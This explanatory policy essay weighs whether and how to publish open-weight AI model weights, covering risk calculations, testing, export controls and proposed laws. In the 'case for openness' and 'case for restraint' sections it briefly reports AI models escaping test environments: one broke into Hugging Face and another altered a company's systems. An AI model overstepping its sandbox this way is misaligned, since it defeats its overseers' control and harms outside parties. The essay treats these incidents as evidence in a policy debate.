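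A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses most of its means of finding out whether the decision was right, because it receives no records from private copies. If a researcher discovers a dangerous ability a year later, the developer can warn the public but can't retrain those copies. Bengio and colleagues also mention that attackers can study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, whose providers would normally limit and watch such probing. A company that publishes one model may therefore weaken the guardrails on the others it hosts.

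### How sure a developer has to be

A short calculation shows how much irreversibility raises the standard of evidence:

expected harm = chance that the model is dangerous × harm per month × months until the harm stops

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its new model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would cause £10 million of added harm a month (all figures here are invented). If the developer hosts the model and would stop any misuse within a month, the expected harm is £1 million. If it publishes the weights and the misuse continues for two years, the expected harm is £24 million. To bring that down to £1 million, the developer would have to reduce the chance that the model is dangerous to about 0.4 percent.

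The added harm stops sooner if somebody else publishes an equally capable model, since criminals could then use that one instead. If this happens after six months, the developer only needs to get the chance down to about 1.7 percent. The standard is therefore strictest for a model that is much more capable than any that people can already download.

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer also has to allow for tools that nobody has built yet, for example by testing with a larger computing budget than the actors in its profiles have today. The provider of a hosted model can instead test it again whenever better tools appear, and tighten its guardrails if the result is worse.

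### The steps before publication

A careful developer would work in this order:

1. Name the actors. Nobody vets the people who download a model, so the list has to include skilled groups that can alter it and unskilled people who buy the altered version.
2. Remove the safeguards and test what remains. The testers should retrain the model as a capable attacker would, and give it the tools an attacker would use.
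3. Compare the result with the best models already available to download, after altering those in the same way.
4. Consult security agencies. They may know that a particular group is looking for such a model, or that water companies can't yet withstand the attacks it makes easier. They need the model weeks before the planned date, and the developer should ask for their reasons as well as their verdict.
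5. Publish, delay or withhold.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The altered model adds little to what altered public models can do | Publish the weights together with the test results |
| It adds a good deal, but defenders could prepare within months | Delay, and host the model in the meantime |
| It could add severe harm that no defence would stop in time, or the tests are too weak to tell | Withhold the weights and offer hosted access at most |

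While a developer hosts a model, it can watch what people try to do with it, which no laboratory test can show. Bengio and colleagues mention two other ways to find problems before a model is widely available. The developer can give auditors full access before release, or it can release the model to progressively larger groups. A developer that delays publishing the weights should set a date or condition for ending the delay, or it will end up refusing to publish without having had to justify the refusal.

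### OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss

OpenAI followed most of these steps before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Its worst-case study specified an attacker and tested an altered version of the model, but compared that version with Chinese models that OpenAI hadn't altered. Chief executive Sam Altman had postponed the release in July for more safety tests, noting that the company couldn't pull the weights back afterwards. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), three independent expert groups reviewed the study's method.

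OpenAI published the original model's weights because the altered version stayed below the "High" level the company had defined in advance and seemed to add only a little to what was already public. This was a reasonable decision given the evidence available in August 2025.

The same reasoning would permit far more now that Kimi K3.1 Pro is public. An American company could publish a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5 and truthfully report that it added little to the hacking ability already available. The company couldn't conclude anything about biology from this, because a model may match the public ones in one field and be well ahead of them in another. A developer has to make the comparison separately for each harm and should base its decision to publish on the worst result.

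### What Chinese developers disclose

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and outsiders know little about how their makers decide to publish them. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, claims that American developers evaluate their models rigorously and document them at length, while Chinese developers "do neither". This is too sweeping, since Z.ai helped write a framework for managing the risks of open weights, but the framework doesn't show what Z.ai found when it tested a particular model. Moonshot and DeepSeek may run private tests.

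Governments have filled part of the gap. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. The British and American testing centres released their joint assessment on 23 July, four days before the weights were available. The British result for Kimi K3.1 Pro, however, appeared in December, after the weights. Results that arrive after publication can still warn defenders, but they can't influence the decision to publish. According to Just Security, American testers examined DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the Commerce Department held back the results for months.

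Outside testers also can't retrain a model without its weights. Unless the developer shares the weights before publishing them, a government can test the version it is offered but has to guess what an attacker could do with the model after retraining it.

### The case for openness

The best example of open weights helping defenders is Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in by AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test with their safeguards off broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing models. Uren (2026) explains in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the break-in with leading hosted models. Their guardrails got in the way because the evidence consisted of real attack commands and the providers couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2,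 the Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

Trusted access could now solve part of that problem, since OpenAI's Daybreak programme lets vetted defenders use a hosted model to investigate break-ins. But it wouldn't have given Hugging Face as much privacy as running its own model, because a company that does so doesn't have to send stolen passwords or customers' records to anybody. Hospitals and law firms have similar reasons to keep their data on their own systems.

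Researchers also benefit, because having the weights lets them look for flaws the developer missed and repeat one another's experiments on a model that doesn't change. Bengio and colleagues add that people who could never afford to train a leading model can adapt an open one to a minority language or to medical notes.

Businesses care most about price. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked American lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies had published a joint letter against a ban. OpenAI signed a few days later, according to CEPA, a Washington research institute. Some signatories would lose money under a ban, including Nvidia, which sells chips for running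 models.

The remaining argument is that open weights make users less dependent on a model's supplier and its government. When the American government cut foreign nationals off from Fable 5 in June, every customer in the world lost the model. No government could have done this to a downloaded copy. But open weights don't remove dependence entirely. Sharma argues that Chinese companies give the weights away to sell the services around them. Just Security points out that Kimi K3's licence also requires larger companies that offer the model as a service to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot.

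### The case for restraint

Advocates of openness usually expect wide access to favour defenders, because more people can look for flaws and fix them. Zhang doubts that this still holds in computer security. Defenders have to guard against every method of attack, even though an attacker needs only one that works, and they can't yet trust AI tools enough to install them in the systems most at risk. He cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI favours attackers, at least in the short term.

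Hugging Face's experience fits both sides of this dispute. An open model helped the company recover, but Uren expects open-weight models to become capable of the same kind of break-in before long, and somebody will then remove their safeguards. A company with specialists and its own computers can make good use of a free model for defence, but a small firm with neither faces the attacks and benefits little from the model.

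In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) opposes banning models just because they are open, but wants them to pass the same review as closed ones. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why this should exempt it from the tests that Muse Spark 1.1 had to undergo.

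The two camps differ most over who should bear the burden of proof. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay of July 2026, accepts that publication is effectively irreversible but would still require extraordinary evidence before anyone blocks a release. Even then, it would allow a block only if safeguards in products and rules about their use couldn't prevent a serious danger in time. MacCarthy would make the developer reduce the risk to an acceptable level before publishing the weights. Because tests can't prove that a model is safe, almost no capable model will ever qualify for release if the developer has to prove safety. Tests can reveal danger, but if the government has to prove it before blocking a release, the proof will often come after the weights have been published.

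The burden of proof could reasonably depend on how far a model is ahead of those already public. A developer whose model, with its guardrails removed, does no better than public ones shouldn't have to prove much, while a developer whose model is months ahead should have to make a strong case for publishing it. Many releases could still each add a little risk under this rule, so somebody would also have to review the total.

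### American policy since 2024

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It proposed that officials collect evidence, evaluate it and act if the risks grew. Zhang notes that the NTIA and the British testers both recognise limits on publication as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that there is no clear mechanism for deciding when to use them. The NTIA's advice was sensible for the models of 2024, but it depends on officials being able to act before a dangerous release. They can't do that if they first assess a model a month after its weights appear.

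The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 also exempted open models. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the rule covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, but not weights that a developer had published. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that policymakers had been debating a ban on open-weight models only a year earlier. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) interpreted his comments as support for exporting such models rather than controlling them.

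Moonshot's Kimi K3 tested this position in July 2026. Officials accused Moonshot of copying American models and threatened sanctions. It seemed certain to Uren that some Chinese companies would go on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. By mid-October the department had not listed any for copying, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). Washington was relying instead on limits on government purchases and on support for American open models.

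The White House's voluntary testing scheme excludes open models. Nothing in its text restricts open models once developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the US government might still review an open-weight model if the model's abilities increased sharply.

As a result, the United States reviews closed models, which a company can still correct after release, but exempts open models, which nobody can correct once the weights are published. The exemption makes some sense as long as open models trail closed ones, because officials will usually have examined a closed model of similar ability some months earlier. This gives them advance warning but no way to prevent the open model's release.

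### Where export controls can work

Export controls suit goods that have to cross a border. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, finds that controls on software and data have done far worse than controls on physical goods. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, accepts that a developer loses control once the weights are public. He argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A government has roughly four places to apply pressure:

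| Point of control | What it can stop | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before their first publication | A release by a developer under that government's control | Developers in other countries publish anyway |
| Access to a hosted model | Use by foreigners, if the provider can identify them | Anthropic couldn't check nationality, so it cut everybody off |
| Advanced chips | Training of the next model, and large-scale use of existing ones | Smuggling, and chips that companies rent abroad |
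| Companies that host foreign models | Easy commercial access inside the country | Private copies, and hosts elsewhere |

Chips are the only physical goods in the table, and even they get past the controls. According to Just Security, Kratsios has said that Moonshot obtained advanced chips both directly and through computing clusters in Thailand. If he is right, the controls did not fully block Moonshot's access, but without them the company might have published a stronger model sooner.

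Just Security suggests that the Commerce Department could restrict American companies' hosting of Chinese models under the powers it used against the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky in 2024. It recommends public testing first, so that any restriction rests on evidence. Such a rule would make an unguarded model less convenient for an American novice or fraud gang, but it would not affect a Chinese or Russian intelligence service with its own copy.

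### China's draft controls

China's government has power over Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai that Washington lacks. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for both openness in AI and "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against considering only the call for openness, because Chinese policy routinely insists on both and Beijing hadn't yet decided how to balance them.

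In a draft of 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

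The licensing matters more than the exemption for already public material, since nobody can recall that material. If licensing applies to the weights of new models, Chinese officials will be able to check them before publication, when a control is most likely to work. They might use it to protect commercial secrets rather than to control dangerous abilities, though the commerce ministry gives preventing misuse as one of its aims. The proposal didn't stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro a few weeks after the draft appeared.

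### Bills in the US Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Bearing on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | A block helps only if it comes before publication |
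| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Acts at the one moment when a refusal is fully effective |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions | Evaluators could see a model early, but a criminal's deliberate misuse isn't an unintended action by the model |

A Chinese developer could ignore all three laws when it publishes abroad, so they would bind American developers most. The laws might also face a challenge in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution, but advises lawmakers to build free-speech protections into any licensing system. That would probably mean published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal, which would also protect developers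 from officials who avoid making a decision.

### Measures after publication

Once a dangerous model is public, governments and companies can still punish people who misuse it, protect their targets, and make the model harder to find. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) reject a simple choice between open and closed models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they recommend preparing society as well as improving technical safeguards.

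Sharing sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove models that have been altered for harmful purposes. MacCarthy wants the law to go further and ban open models that fail a safety assessment, enforced through these sites and the large cloud companies. He responds to the objection that criminals would download the models anyway by noting that countries ban guns even though some criminals still get them. The comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because a gun has to be made and carried across a border, while a file can be copied for free. Illegal images are a closer parallel. Bans haven't eliminated these images, but they keep them off ordinary websites and let police act against anyone who holds them. A ban on open models that fail the assessment would deter companies and casual users but would barely affect a state.

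Sellers of altered models are a more promising target. They need customers, payments and usually a server, all of which police can trace, and one arrest can cut off many buyers who lack the skill to replace the product. Britain can outlaw tools made for generating child abuse imagery because nobody has a legitimate use for them. Models that don't refuse requests can have legitimate uses, so lawmakers have to define the offence carefully. Hugging Face's investigators, for example, needed a model that wouldn't refuse to discuss attacks. Outlawing the sale of models for use in crime wouldn't affect them, but they might break a law against removing refusals.

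Companies that make DNA to order can keep screening orders once a model is public, and may also verify customers' identities. This would seriously hinder a lone novice only if every supplier did it, because a determined buyer needs just one careless supplier. It would not affect a state laboratory that makes its own DNA and so places no orders. Bengio and colleagues caution that there is little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against AI-assisted threats.

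For hacking, the most useful measure is to repair software faster. In July the developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, disclosed 442 flaws in three days. Uren thinks AI tools probably found them. Each published repair protects the organisations that install it, but also shows attackers where to look in systems that haven't been updated. Some old equipment can't be updated, but its owners can limit the damage by keeping backups offline and separating the network into sections. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so a hospital that takes eight months to install an update will still be exposed when anyone can download a model able to exploit the flaw.
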